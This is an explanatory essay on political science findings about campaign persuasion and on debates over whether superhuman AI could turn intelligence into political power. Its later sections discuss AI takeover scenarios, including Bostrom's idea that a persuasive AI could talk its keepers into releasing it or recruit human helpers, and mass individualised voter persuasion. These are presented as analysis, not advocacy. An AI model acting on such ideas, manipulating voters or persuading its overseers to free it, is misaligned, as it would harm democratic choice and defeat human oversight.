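# Campaign persuasion, election fundamentals and the limits of political skill, for people and for AI

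## What it means for political skill to have flat returns

Election campaigns try to change whom people vote for and to get existing supporters to the polls. Political scientists have studied the first of these since the 1940s, and much of their research has found "minimal effects", meaning that campaigns change very few people's choice of candidate. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this research because they want to know whether a system much more intelligent than any human strategist could turn its intelligence into political power, and human campaigners are the closest evidence available. If brilliant campaigners do hardly better than ordinary ones, a superhuman campaigner might do hardly better either. Whether that follows depends on why skill makes so little difference, if it does make little difference.

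The *returns to skill* are how much more an actor achieves for each increase in ability. Chess has steep returns. Stronger players reliably beat weaker ones, and the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the best humans can no longer compete with software on an ordinary laptop. Their example of flat returns is trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone, where a large advantage in intelligence helps very little.

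In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, puts the idea in economists' terms by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in a given task. A task held up by missing data, slow experiments or other people's habits gains little from more intelligence, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He expects such limits to loosen over time, as intelligence is used to find ways around them.

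The economist Jones (2025) formalized the idea of flat returns in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In Jones's model, research consists of many tasks, and doing one superbly cannot fully make up for doing another slowly. A 1% improvement in the machines speeds up research by 1% times their share of the research budget, or 0.3% if that share is 30%. As the machines improve further, their share of spending falls, and so does the gain from the next improvement. In the extreme case where tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, machines that were infinitely good at half the tasks would make research twice as fast as it is with people alone, because the whole budget would go to the other half. Jones was writing about research, but campaigns also depend on a slow input, voters' attention.

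### Level and slope

"Do campaigns matter?" can be a question about the *level* of influence, meaning how different the result would be if a candidate did not campaign at all, or about the *slope*, meaning how much a candidate gains by replacing an average campaigner with a better one. Suppose a candidate who didn't campaign would lose ten percentage points, an average campaign would win back all ten, and the best campaign ever run would win back eleven. Campaigning would then matter enormously, but even the most skilled campaigner would gain only one point more than an average one.

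Gelman and King describe presidential races in roughly this way in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*. They ask why polls swing wildly (Michael Dukakis led by 17 points at one stage in 1988 and lost by 8) when forecasts made before the general election campaign, based on conditions such as the economy and party loyalty, come close to the final vote. They argue that the campaign teaches voters where the candidates stand on things the voters already care about. It lasts long enough, and both sides have enough money, for the effects of early blunders and misunderstandings to fade. The campaign therefore matters, but they expect the details of a competent one to make little difference.

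A low average effect can also hide a real difference between better and worse practice. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimate that the average effect of campaign contact on candidate choice is zero. Yet in a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that the canvassing organisation Working America used early experiments to find the groups of voters who did respond. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition.

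Estimates of the returns to political skill from past elections cover only the range of ability that human campaigners span. Beyond that range, the returns may stay the same or change.

### Why returns could look flat

Voters may simply resist. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, worked out what resistance implies, using interviews with 758 Americans at three points in the 1980 presidential campaign. Bartels treated each person's opinion as a weighted average:

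new opinion = (1 − w) × old opinion + w × message

Here w is the share of the person's total information that arrived during the campaign. After correcting for noise in survey answers, Bartels estimated w at a little over one third between February and September. Without the correction, the estimate was above 80%, because noise makes stable opinions look changeable.

If a voter rates Ronald Reagan at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, a message at 52.5 moves the voter to 50 when w is 80%. When w is one third, the same change requires a message at 70. Most campaign messages are closer than that to what people already believe, so most of them change little.

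Making the persuader more intelligent does not change how much weight voters give to new information relative to their existing opinions. To persuade them more, an AI would have to offer information they had not come across, or focus on subjects where that weight, w, is high. Bartels expected opinions to change most about new candidates and new issues, on which people have not yet made up their minds.

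Political skill can also work without visibly changing the result, because opposing campaigns can cancel each other out. If one campaign moves 100,000 votes and its rival moves 100,000 back, the result is the same as if neither had moved any. Bartels found some evidence of this in 1980, when some effects of television news were of similar size for both candidates and so did not change the outcome. Gelman and King limit their claim to races in which the two sides have roughly equal resources, and note that money does influence the result in lopsided congressional races and ballot measures.

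This explanation is much less reassuring about AI than resistance is. If only one side had a capable system, no equal effort would offset it, and it would have its full effect. If both sides had comparable systems, their efforts would balance again, at a higher level. Barak and Edelman therefore think the right comparison is between an AI with long-range plans of its own and people who have AI tools to help them, rather than between such an AI and unaided people.

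The last explanation is that politics is unpredictable, and a clever plan is useful only if the planner can foresee roughly what it will lead to. Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting, where elaborate models are much better than simple ones a few days ahead but barely better at long range. Amodei agrees about chaotic systems, and says that even a very powerful AI would see only slightly further ahead in them than people and computers do now.

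Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army test scores as evidence that long-range leadership requires less raw reasoning power. The average mayor or member of parliament had scored higher than about three quarters of the men tested, while the average doctor had scored higher than nearly nine in ten. This is weak evidence because the scores show who gets the jobs but don't measure how much better a smarter mayor governs.

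The argument is also harder to apply to elections, because presidential results are fairly easy to forecast. But nobody can foresee the effect of a particular speech, scandal or slogan. If this unpredictability is the obstacle, an AI would gain little from grand strategy, but it could still gain from trying many things quickly and keeping what works, much as Working America did by hand.

### How researchers isolate an effect

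Election results on their own cannot separate these explanations, and neither can comparisons between people who saw a message and people who did not. Regular viewers of television news, for instance, differ from everyone else in age, education and race, all of which bear on politics. The remedy is a randomised comparison. Researchers take a list of, say, 20,000 voters, let chance pick the 10,000 whom canvassers will visit, and later ask all of them how they voted. Chance makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the visit. If 52% of the first group and 50% of the second chose the candidate, the *persuasion effect* is two percentage points. (A percentage point is a difference between two percentages. The same change is a 4% increase in the candidate's votes, and headlines sometimes prefer the bigger number.)

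Such a test also avoids part of the cancellation problem. Both groups are exposed to the same rival campaign, so the comparison measures the effect of one side's extra visit even if the two campaigns cancelled each other out overall.

A *field experiment* runs this comparison inside a real campaign, where people can bin the leaflet or shut the door. A *survey experiment* pays participants and makes sure they see the message. Survey experiments are cheaper and more precise, but they overstate the effect a message has in a real campaign. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey-experiment effect would remain if the same video ran as an advertisement that YouTube viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so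 even specialists have only a vague idea of how to convert survey results into real-world effects.

Persuasion is also different from *mobilisation*, which means getting supporters to vote. Persuading a voter to switch from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, while mobilising a supporter who would have stayed at home changes it by one. But campaigns can mobilise many people even where they persuade very few. Enos and Fowler (2015) estimate that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout by seven to eight percentage points in the most heavily targeted states, mainly through traditional ground campaigning. They found no sign that additional contacts brought diminishing gains. Because both parties were mobilising their supporters, even an increase that large can leave the margin almost unchanged.

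### From message to vote

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller (1992) divided persuasion into steps, the first two of which have shaped most later work. A person must *receive* a message, by coming across it and taking it in, before they can *accept* it. People who follow politics closely receive far more messages, but they also reject more of what they hear because they are better at noticing when a message clashes with their values or party.

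The two tendencies have opposite effects on persuasion. Suppose that close followers of politics receive 80% of a campaign's messages and accept 5% of those, so that 4% of all its messages persuade them. People who ignore politics might accept 30% but receive only 10%, which gives 3%. Someone in between, who receives 40% and accepts 20%, would be the most likely to change their mind, at 8%. The figures are invented, but they show why a campaign has trouble persuading the people most open to its arguments, who hear few of them.

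The reception half of the theory has held up better than the acceptance half. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested both on the 1988 Canadian election, where the main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But more aware voters were no more likely to accept or reject the parties' messages according to their existing leanings. Apparently, the issue was so hotly debated that even inattentive voters could connect it to their values.

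Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) stood by the core of the model but conceded that the book had understated the importance of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as fear of communism or hatred of taxes. Zaller also cited the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions when polled but give those positions little weight in choosing a candidate, so changing their attitudes does not necessarily change their votes.

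Adding a target list at one end and the passage of time at the other turns the two steps into a sum:

**votes moved = people targeted × reach × persuasion effect × persistence**

*Reach* is the share of targeted people who take in the message or have the conversation. *Persistence* is the share of the effect that remains by election day. The following invented cases each start from one million targeted voters.

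| Case | Reach | Persuasion effect | Persistence | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong conversation, everyone takes part | 100% | 10 points | 50% | 50,000 |
| Same conversation, few take part | 1% | 10 points | 50% | 500 |
| Twice as persuasive, few take part | 1% | 20 points | 50% | 1,000 |
| Weak advertisement, most people see it | 80% | 0.5 points | 50% | 2,000 |

At a reach of 1%, a strongly persuasive conversation persuades fewer people in total than a more widely seen advertisement with one twentieth of its effect per person, even if the conversation becomes twice as persuasive.

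Real figures can closely resemble the second row. Chen and colleagues had chatbots argue to paid participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still up about 5 points roughly a month later, a persistence of about 38%. When the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, 8,253 users saw one and 73 held a conversation of at least two messages, a reach of 0.9%. At those rates, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

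Even that number rests on some generous assumptions: that a change of view on tuition counts as a vote, that strangers on social media respond as strongly as paid participants, and that a rival campaign does nothing in reply.

Some of the four terms have more room for improvement than others. A conversation that already moves people by 10 points could become at most ten times as effective, and the practical limit is far lower because many of the people it reaches already agree with it. A reach of 1% could in principle grow a hundredfold.

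## Three views of what superior intelligence could achieve in politics

Nobody has seen a superhuman campaigner, so predictions about one depend on why human campaigners achieve as little as they do. Some writers think politics is too unpredictable, and depends too much on trust, for extra intelligence to help much. Some political scientists think campaign skill wins votes, but opponents of similar skill win them back. Others think human candidates achieve little because they can talk to only a few people at a time, a limit that would not apply to software.

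### Intelligence adds little

Barak and Edelman wrote their 2022 essay in answer to the fear that an AI with goals of its own could outmanoeuvre humanity. They assume for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform people in many fields, and they expect it to overtake people in software engineering, hacking and marketing over the next few decades. They doubt that it would be much better than people at being a president or a chief executive, who must choose strategies that take years to prove right or wrong. According to a note at the top of the copy on the LessWrong forum, the essay's views are closer to Barak's than to Edelman's.

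Their main argument builds on the comparison with weather forecasting. A plan is only as good as the planner's forecast of its effects. Better forecasters have less of an advantage the further ahead they look, until even the best do no better than someone who assumes that things will go much as they usually do. Beyond that point, extra intelligence cannot improve the forecast or a plan that relies on it.

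Suppose a plan works only if ten guesses about other people's reactions are all correct. A planner who is right 90% of the time will succeed in 35% of attempts, and one who is right 80% of the time in 11%, so a modest advantage in judgement triples the success rate. If the guesses are about events so distant that the better planner is right 52% of the time and the other 50%, both will fail more than 99.8% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how a planner can be cleverer than everyone else and still almost always fail with a ten-step plan.

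Barak and Edelman expect little in business or government from the kind of elaborate strategy common in chess, where a computer may give up its queen for an advantage that no human can yet see. They imagine two ways for a company to use AI. In the first, an AI adviser recommends decisions and explains how each would improve something measurable, such as revenue or market share. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation and works only if everyone keeps to it, so the company has to trust it blindly. They see strong evidence that AI would be useful for low-level decisions once someone has set the overall strategy. They find it plausible, though less well supported, that an AI adviser could help to set the strategy itself, and they see little or no evidence that a strategy like the AI chief executive's would bring any benefit.

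The political writer Hanania reached a similar conclusion in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, but professed low confidence in it. (The title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.) Hanania thinks extra intelligence is useless for very easy and very hard problems, and that most problems are one or the other. Someone with an IQ of 120 would probably have more sensible ideas about how the United States could bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much.

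Hanania argues that an AI couldn't master politics the way computers mastered chess, by playing against itself millions of times. A chess program practises on the real game, but a simulated society is only a model, which the AI would have to check against a real society it does not control. Societies are also hard to model because the number of relationships grows much faster than the number of people. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people form 3 pairs, six form 15, and a town of 10,000 forms about 50 million.

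Barak and Edelman add that long sequences of actions are hard to learn from experience. In reinforcement learning, a system tries sequences of actions and learns from the reward at the end. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, few long sequences reach a reward. With a 5% risk at each step, about 60% of ten-step attempts would survive, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts. A campaign also can't return to an earlier point in an election and try a different move, as a chess program can in a game.

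The strongest objections came from readers. In the LessWrong discussion, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that chaos makes a system unpredictable only within fixed bounds, and that wealth and technology have kept growing without yet reaching a limit. An actor could therefore make long-range plans to accumulate wealth and technology without predicting events in detail. Barak replied that a simple rule captures such trends about as well as a complicated one, and that the rest is noise. If so, raising money and making allies is a good plan, but any competent politician can think of it.

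Hanania conceded more after a reader pointed out that someone driving from Los Angeles to New York doesn't have to model every other driver, only to head north-east and avoid the nearest cars. In *Comments on Can a Paperclip Maximizer*, Hanania accepted the point and wrote that complexity theory now seemed the wrong way to think about the problem. The readers who prompted this were mostly thinking of an AI that kills or threatens people, which takes less understanding of society than governing it. But the driver's method would also suit a campaign, because an AI that couldn't foresee the state of the race a year ahead could still choose the best reply to each morning's news.

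### What the Swedish test scores can show

The Swedish army test scores that Barak and Edelman cite come from *Who Becomes A Politician?* by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), a study of whether a democracy can attract competent leaders and still represent the whole population. The scores are for men only. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and someone who scores one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about 84% of people.

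| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

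Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a country or a company, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean, but their scores are well below that level. They also find it implausible that companies are overlooking cleverer candidates, given how much companies pay their chief executives.

Other readers objected that a job can reward intelligence strongly and still go to people of moderately high intelligence, because it rewards other traits too. Suppose political success depends equally on ten unrelated traits, including intelligence, charm, stamina and luck, and that the one person in a thousand with the highest total wins office. The winners would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though an extra standard deviation of intelligence would help a candidate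 as much as an extra standard deviation of any other trait.

Under the same rule, a candidate who was average in the other nine traits could win office by scoring 9.8 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. No human comes near that score, so data on human office-holders cannot show whether this would work. It would work only if intelligence can make up for a lack of charm. If the traits cannot substitute for one another, as in the extreme case of Jones's model of research, a candidate without charm would lose at any level of intelligence. The Swedish averages are compatible with both possibilities.

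In the discussion, Edelman accepted that the point about chief executives might be the essay's weakest. He added that even if greater intelligence made leaders better, human leaders might get the same benefit from AI tools.

Barak and Edelman also answer the objection that the range of human ability is a poor guide to abilities far beyond it. In computing, a machine that passes a fairly low threshold of complexity can run any program that any other machine can run, given enough time and memory. They suggest that humans passed a similar threshold long ago. Since then, what people can achieve has depended on how many work together and what knowledge they inherit, rather than on how clever each one is. Newton, for example, achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was smarter. On this view, there is no second threshold that would put an AI as far above people as people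 are above chimpanzees.

However, the argument from universality depends on having "enough time", and a campaign has only until election day. An old laptop can run the same programs as a supercomputer, but it won't finish a big calculation in a week. The argument makes it less likely that an AI would have ideas that no group of humans could ever follow, but it does not rule out an AI that has ordinary good ideas far faster than a campaign staff can.

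### Persuading a dog, and trusting a president

Barak and Edelman say much less about persuasion itself, which they call "social manipulation". They are sceptical, and their argument is that it is hard to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. One LessWrong reader answered that a person is clearly better than another dog at getting the bone, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Another pointed out that nobody can convince a rock of anything either, because only something complex enough to understand a reason can be convinced. Most voters, unlike dogs, can follow an argument about taxes.

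Their scepticism about persuasion also fits badly with the rest of their theory. They expect AI to excel at short-horizon tasks with checkable results. Winning over one voter in one conversation is such a task, because it takes ten minutes and a survey question at the end shows whether it worked. They also list marketing among the fields where AI will surpass people. The prediction-horizon argument gives us reason to doubt that an AI could plan a thirty-year rise to power, but not that it could write a better advertisement or hold a better doorstep conversation.

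The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a different case in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. Someone replied that, by this definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, closely followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that his definition had confused intelligence with power, since people who are exceptionally good at abstract reasoning, such as physicists, do not run the world.

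According to Patel, power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make large numbers of people cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers stripped out everything except strategic reasoning. Training an AI to be very good at coding does not give it authority over anyone.

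Patel believes that intelligence is powerful when many people have it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with success among nations. He therefore expects companies run by AI to overtake their rivals through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outwit everyone.

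Patel's readers raised the same selection problem that affects the Swedish scores. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and argued that power can depend heavily on intelligence and also on charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks. Another suggested that a superintelligent AI might differ from people the way people differ from lions, in which case comparisons between humans are of little help.

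Authority explains what presidents can do in office, but in a democracy they must first win it through votes. A more capable campaigner might therefore still be better at acquiring the authority that Patel says intelligence cannot replace. His argument is strongest against an AI that seeks power in its own name, since few people would regard it as legitimate, and weaker against one that works for a human candidate, who can supply the legitimacy.

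### Competition hides skill

The political scientists John Sides and Lynn Vavreck argue that campaigns can strongly influence voters without changing the result. For *The Gamble*, their book about the 2012 presidential election between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, they repeatedly surveyed 45,000 Americans and gathered data on advertising in 210 media markets, according to UCLA's *New book challenges popular understanding*. Each candidate spent about a billion dollars, and their advertising largely cancelled out.

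Vavreck compares the race to a tug-of-war in which the flag on the rope stays still because both teams are pulling equally hard. If one side had stopped, or "discovered a better strategy for pulling, you would have seen the flag fly". An article in Salon (2013) reports that a candidate who ran twice as many advertisements as the opponent in a media market gained about two points in the polls there, but that the gain vanished within a day or so.

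In symbols, the idea is that

margin = F + a − b

where F is the margin that the economy, party loyalty and other fundamentals would produce by themselves, a is what one campaign adds and b is what the other takes away. If a and b are both 5 points, the margin is F. If both campaigns double in quality, it is still F. Suppose that every presidential campaign in living memory has been worth between 4.5 and 5.5 points, because the parties raise similar sums and hire from the same pool of consultants. The difference between the two campaigns could then never exceed one point, and a historian would find almost no connection between skill and victory.

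The historian would find the same thing if returns to skill were flat, but the two explanations lead to opposite predictions about a campaigner far better than any so far. If the record looks flat only because rivals have always been evenly matched, a campaign worth 15 points would beat an ordinary rival by 10 points more than the fundamentals suggest. If returns are flat, no campaign could be worth 15 points.

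Sides and Vavreck think there are limits to what political skill can achieve. Sides argues that campaigns mostly "activate the political dispositions of voters", bringing people back to the party they already lean towards. After Romney's remark that 47% of Americans could not be persuaded to take responsibility for their lives, some of his supporters told pollsters they were undecided, but few moved to Obama. When Romney did well in the first debate two weeks later, they returned, and the polls showed what looked like a surge of new support. A brilliant campaigner might have kept these voters from wavering, but they had already supported Romney before the remark and did so again after the debate. Sides believed that Romney could have done very little to win.

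There is more room for skill in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidate for the general election, because all the candidates belong to the same party and voters cannot use the party label to choose between them. *A rigorous academic account of the 2012 campaign*, a review by the United States Studies Centre, discusses the Republican candidates who rose briefly to prominence in that race. Rick Perry, Herman Cain and Newt Gingrich each received a burst of media attention, but none had the organisation to use it. Rick Santorum won some states but could not build on those wins. Romney had money and a well-run campaign, and won the nomination.

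The primaries also help explain why the finalists seem so similar. If they eliminate bad campaigners early, general elections will be between two good ones, and skill will seem to matter less than it did in the primaries. Similarly, height is a huge advantage in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who will score most in a professional match, because short players rarely get that far.

Some of the economy's apparent effect on elections may also come from political skill. Vavreck's earlier research found that a president seeking a second term needs only moderate growth to win, provided that he takes credit for it. Because nearly every competent president does, the whole effect would appear to come from growth in a forecasting model built on past elections, even though part of it depends on choosing and repeating a message.

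Field experiments are a serious problem for this view, because cancellation cannot hide the effect of a canvasser's visit in them. Kalla and Broockman still found an average effect of zero for campaign contact in general elections. Anyone who believes in hidden skill must therefore look for it in things that experimenters seldom randomise, such as the choice of candidate, the issues a party runs on, or a season of advertising.

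The theory that skilled campaigns cancel each other out also risks being impossible to disprove. Its supporters could treat a visible effect as proof that skill matters, and the lack of one as proof that the other side was skilled too. The theory can be tested when one side has a clear advantage in money, organisation or experience, because the result should then shift in that side's favour.

In the tug-of-war between campaigns, the timing of an AI advantage matters. If the effects of advertising fade within days, a party that had a much better system all summer but lost that advantage in October would gain little from it in November, while a party that had the advantage only in the last week could gain a great deal. To prevent that, rivals would have to match the system before polling day.

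### AI could escape the limits on human campaigners

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate about dangerous AI, lists "social manipulation" among six "cognitive superpowers" that a very advanced system might have. Barak and Edelman give the other five as strategizing, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve AI itself. Bostrom had more than elections in mind, since a system that excelled at persuasion could also recruit human helpers, talk its keepers into releasing it, or convince governments to adopt its policies. Even if it were poor at most other things, it could get the people it persuaded to do them.

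Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in the 2020 essay *Persuasion Tools* that the trouble could begin much earlier. Software for analysing audiences, choosing what people see and talking with them could become powerful without general intelligence or goals of its own. Its owners would supply the goals. This is consistent with Barak and Edelman's theory, in which most of AI's power comes from systems that do short, well-defined tasks for someone else.

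Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar forecast in October 2023. He expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and thought this could lead to some very strange outcomes. The forecast is hard to check because "superhuman" could mean more persuasive than a typical person, more persuasive than the best human in the same situation, or so persuasive that hardly anyone could resist. A chatbot could meet the first standard and still change few votes.

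AI may gain a larger advantage from talking to many people individually at once than from eloquence. In *Comments on Can a Paperclip Maximizer*, Hanania quotes a reader who imagined an AI that was only as convincing as a talented historical leader. Such leaders had to give millions of people the same speech, by radio or from a platform, while the AI could have a private conversation with each of them at the same time. A reader of Patel's essay applied this to elections, arguing that if only one candidate could speak individually with every voter, the other would need some massive advantage to make up for it.

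A human candidate who gave ten minutes to each voter, for twelve hours a day, would meet about 26,000 people in a year. In a country where 150 million people vote, that is fewer than one in 5,000. Candidates therefore recruit volunteers, but volunteers vary in ability, get tired and have to learn the script. Copies of an AI would all be as good as the best one. If one found a better answer to a common objection in the morning, the rest could be using it by the afternoon.

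As Patel's reader noted, this argument does not depend on extraordinary intelligence. It would hold for a system no more persuasive than a good volunteer, if there were enough copies. In the previous section's sum, the argument concerns reach, not the persuasion effect, so even someone who believes that returns to intelligence are completely flat could accept it.

An AI candidate could talk with every voter for ten minutes, but most voters may not want to spend that long discussing politics with anyone. Fewer than 1% of the Meta users who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement went on to talk with the chatbot.

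Trust is a further obstacle. Another reader of Patel's essay replied that an AI able to speak with every voter would still face a "verification gap", because there is no good way to prove that a particular person approved what a system said or did. A voter can hold a candidate to a promise the candidate made directly, but if an AI made it in one of ten million simultaneous conversations, the voter cannot be sure that the candidate knows about it or that the neighbours were not told the opposite. Tailored promises are useful to a campaign only until people compare them, which is easier now that they come with a written record.

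Speed may help less than it seems to. Hanania quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that making scientists think a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because experiments would still take time to run. Similarly, an AI could write a million campaign messages overnight, but it would have to show them to real voters to find out which ones worked. It could get first reactions within a day by talking to many voters at once, but it would have to wait a month to learn whether they still felt the same way a month later.

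People who expect a great deal from AI often say that the human record is weak evidence about abilities far beyond the human range. This is a fair reply to Barak and Edelman, but it also means that the careers of clever and less clever politicians cannot show whether returns to intelligence are flat or steep at superhuman levels. Patel's reader asked whether he was assuming in his essay that Bill Clinton or Stalin was about as persuasive as anyone could be. That would be surprising, since there is no reason to expect that evolution stopped exactly at the limit. But the limit could be slightly or far above Clinton's level, and politicians' biographies cannot show which.

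### Where the views part

All three views are consistent with the fact that presidential campaigns rarely seem to decide the result. They disagree about what happens when circumstances change.

One test is whether a better message or a better canvasser wins more votes from the same voters against the same opponent. Barak and Edelman's comparison with the dog suggests that the gain would be slight. Vavreck's tug-of-war comparison suggests that it should be visible once researchers hold the opposing campaign's effort constant. Primaries and other contests where party labels don't help voters choose offer a related test, because skill can matter more there and the two sides are often badly matched.

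A second disagreement is about how persuasiveness changes as intelligence rises above the human range. If each new generation of AI is more persuasive than the last by about the same amount, Bostrom's superpower becomes more plausible. If systems match skilled people and then stop becoming more persuasive, the limit is more likely to be voters' resistance, which greater intelligence will not remove.

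Even a very persuasive system would change few votes if people ignored it, distrusted it or forgot what it said. The case for a candidate who can talk with everybody depends on how many voters would take part and how long they would stay persuaded. It also assumes that the other candidate has nothing similar. Sides and Vavreck's account gives little reason to expect such an advantage in a presidential race, where both parties can spend a billion dollars, and rather more reason to expect one in a county council race.

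If, as Patel argues, power belongs to whoever already has authority, votes may be the wrong measure of what an AI could achieve. An AI might gain more power by advising a few officials than by persuading millions of citizens. In that case, the fact that extra skill wins few extra votes would offer little protection.

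## How much campaign contact and advertising change votes

The idea that campaigns change few votes dates from a study of the 1940 presidential election. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed the same residents of Erie County, Ohio, each month from May to November. About half already knew in May how they would vote, and only about 8% moved from one candidate to the other. For most people, the campaign confirmed a choice that their party loyalty, religion and social class had already suggested. In 1960 Joseph Klapper extended the conclusion to mass communication in general, which he thought mostly reinforced existing opinions.

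By the early 2000s, many political scientists considered this view out of date. Some objected that rival campaigns might be cancelling each other out, and others pointed to newer studies in which messages did move opinion. But Kalla and Broockman point out that most of those studies did not randomise who saw the message, took place in primaries, or measured opinion long before election day. Kalla and Broockman set out to learn what happens when a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters and researchers measure the effect close to a general election.

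### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman asked other researchers and academic mailing lists for every study, published or not, that credibly measured whether mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television or online advertising changed votes in American elections. They found 40 studies, which gave 29 estimates for contact in the last two months before a general election. The average effect was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of plausible true effects) from −0.29 to 0.55 points. Contact therefore persuades about one voter in 800 by their best estimate, and one in 175 by the most optimistic. Where possible, they used estimates for the people a campaign actually reached, so the small average is not mainly due to unanswered doors and phones.

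The estimates vary no more than chance alone would make them, so it can't be that a few campaigns persuaded many voters and the rest none. Misreported votes in surveys can't explain the zero either, because the average effect was −0.02 points in experiments that randomised whole precincts and used the official count.

The near-zero average depends heavily on one mail experiment by the political scientist Alan Gerber. Its estimate, 0.01 points, was so much more precise than the others that it carries about 72% of the weight. The other 28 estimates average about 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2. That average is still small and compatible with zero, but the upper end of its interval is one voter in 80, compared with one in 175 when Gerber's experiment is included.

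The evidence on face-to-face conversations and phone calls was especially poor. The earlier experiments found an average effect of −2 points, but the estimate was so noisy that the true effect could have been anywhere from about −5 to +1. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies with Working America's canvassers in 2015 and 2016.

In the randomised experiments, Working America first mailed voters an invitation to an online survey. The survey asked dozens of questions on politics, society and culture, so that few people would connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then visited the people who had answered it. They gave the political message to some of those who opened the door and had an unrelated conversation with the others, so that both groups in the comparison had opened the door. To deliver the political message, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter,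 explained that Working America belonged to no party, and described the candidates' records on that issue. Follow-up surveys, rewarded with gift cards, asked both groups about the candidates.

In these experiments, the average effect on opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign was about −0.25 points, give or take 2. Combining the new studies with the older ones gives an average effect of 0.58 points for all personal contact close to a general election, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.7.

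Working America's canvassers did little to persuade voters in the closing weeks of general elections, but lack of skill doesn't explain this. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, their visits raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In North Carolina in 2016, they raised turnout by nearly two points, 43% more than earlier research on canvassing would have predicted.

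### When contact does change votes

Contact has larger effects where the ballot paper gives voters less information to guide their choice. In ballot measures, which are votes on proposed laws, the average effect is 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The average for primaries is higher, at 4.5 points, but it comes from only seven estimates and its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear, and some of the individual results are, but this evidence can't establish whether a typical primary contact has an effect of one point or ten.

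In general elections, the effect of campaign contact depends on timing. Four sets of experiments tested the same kind of contact at different times or measured its effect more than once.

| Contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Same contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor, 2006 | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
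| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | +5.8 | +1.9 | not tested |

The figures are effects in percentage points, and only those in the first column are distinguishable from zero. In Ohio, canvassers persuaded voters in late August and early September, but the effect was no longer detectable by election day. When they repeated the approach in the final weeks, it did not persuade voters even briefly.

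The Texas result comes from what Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues call the first large experiment on paid political advertising (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let the researchers randomise when its advertisements started, and how many ran on television, in 18 of the state's 20 media markets. Interviewers polled voters in every market each day during the experiment. The main television advertisement showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry said how proud he was of Texas.

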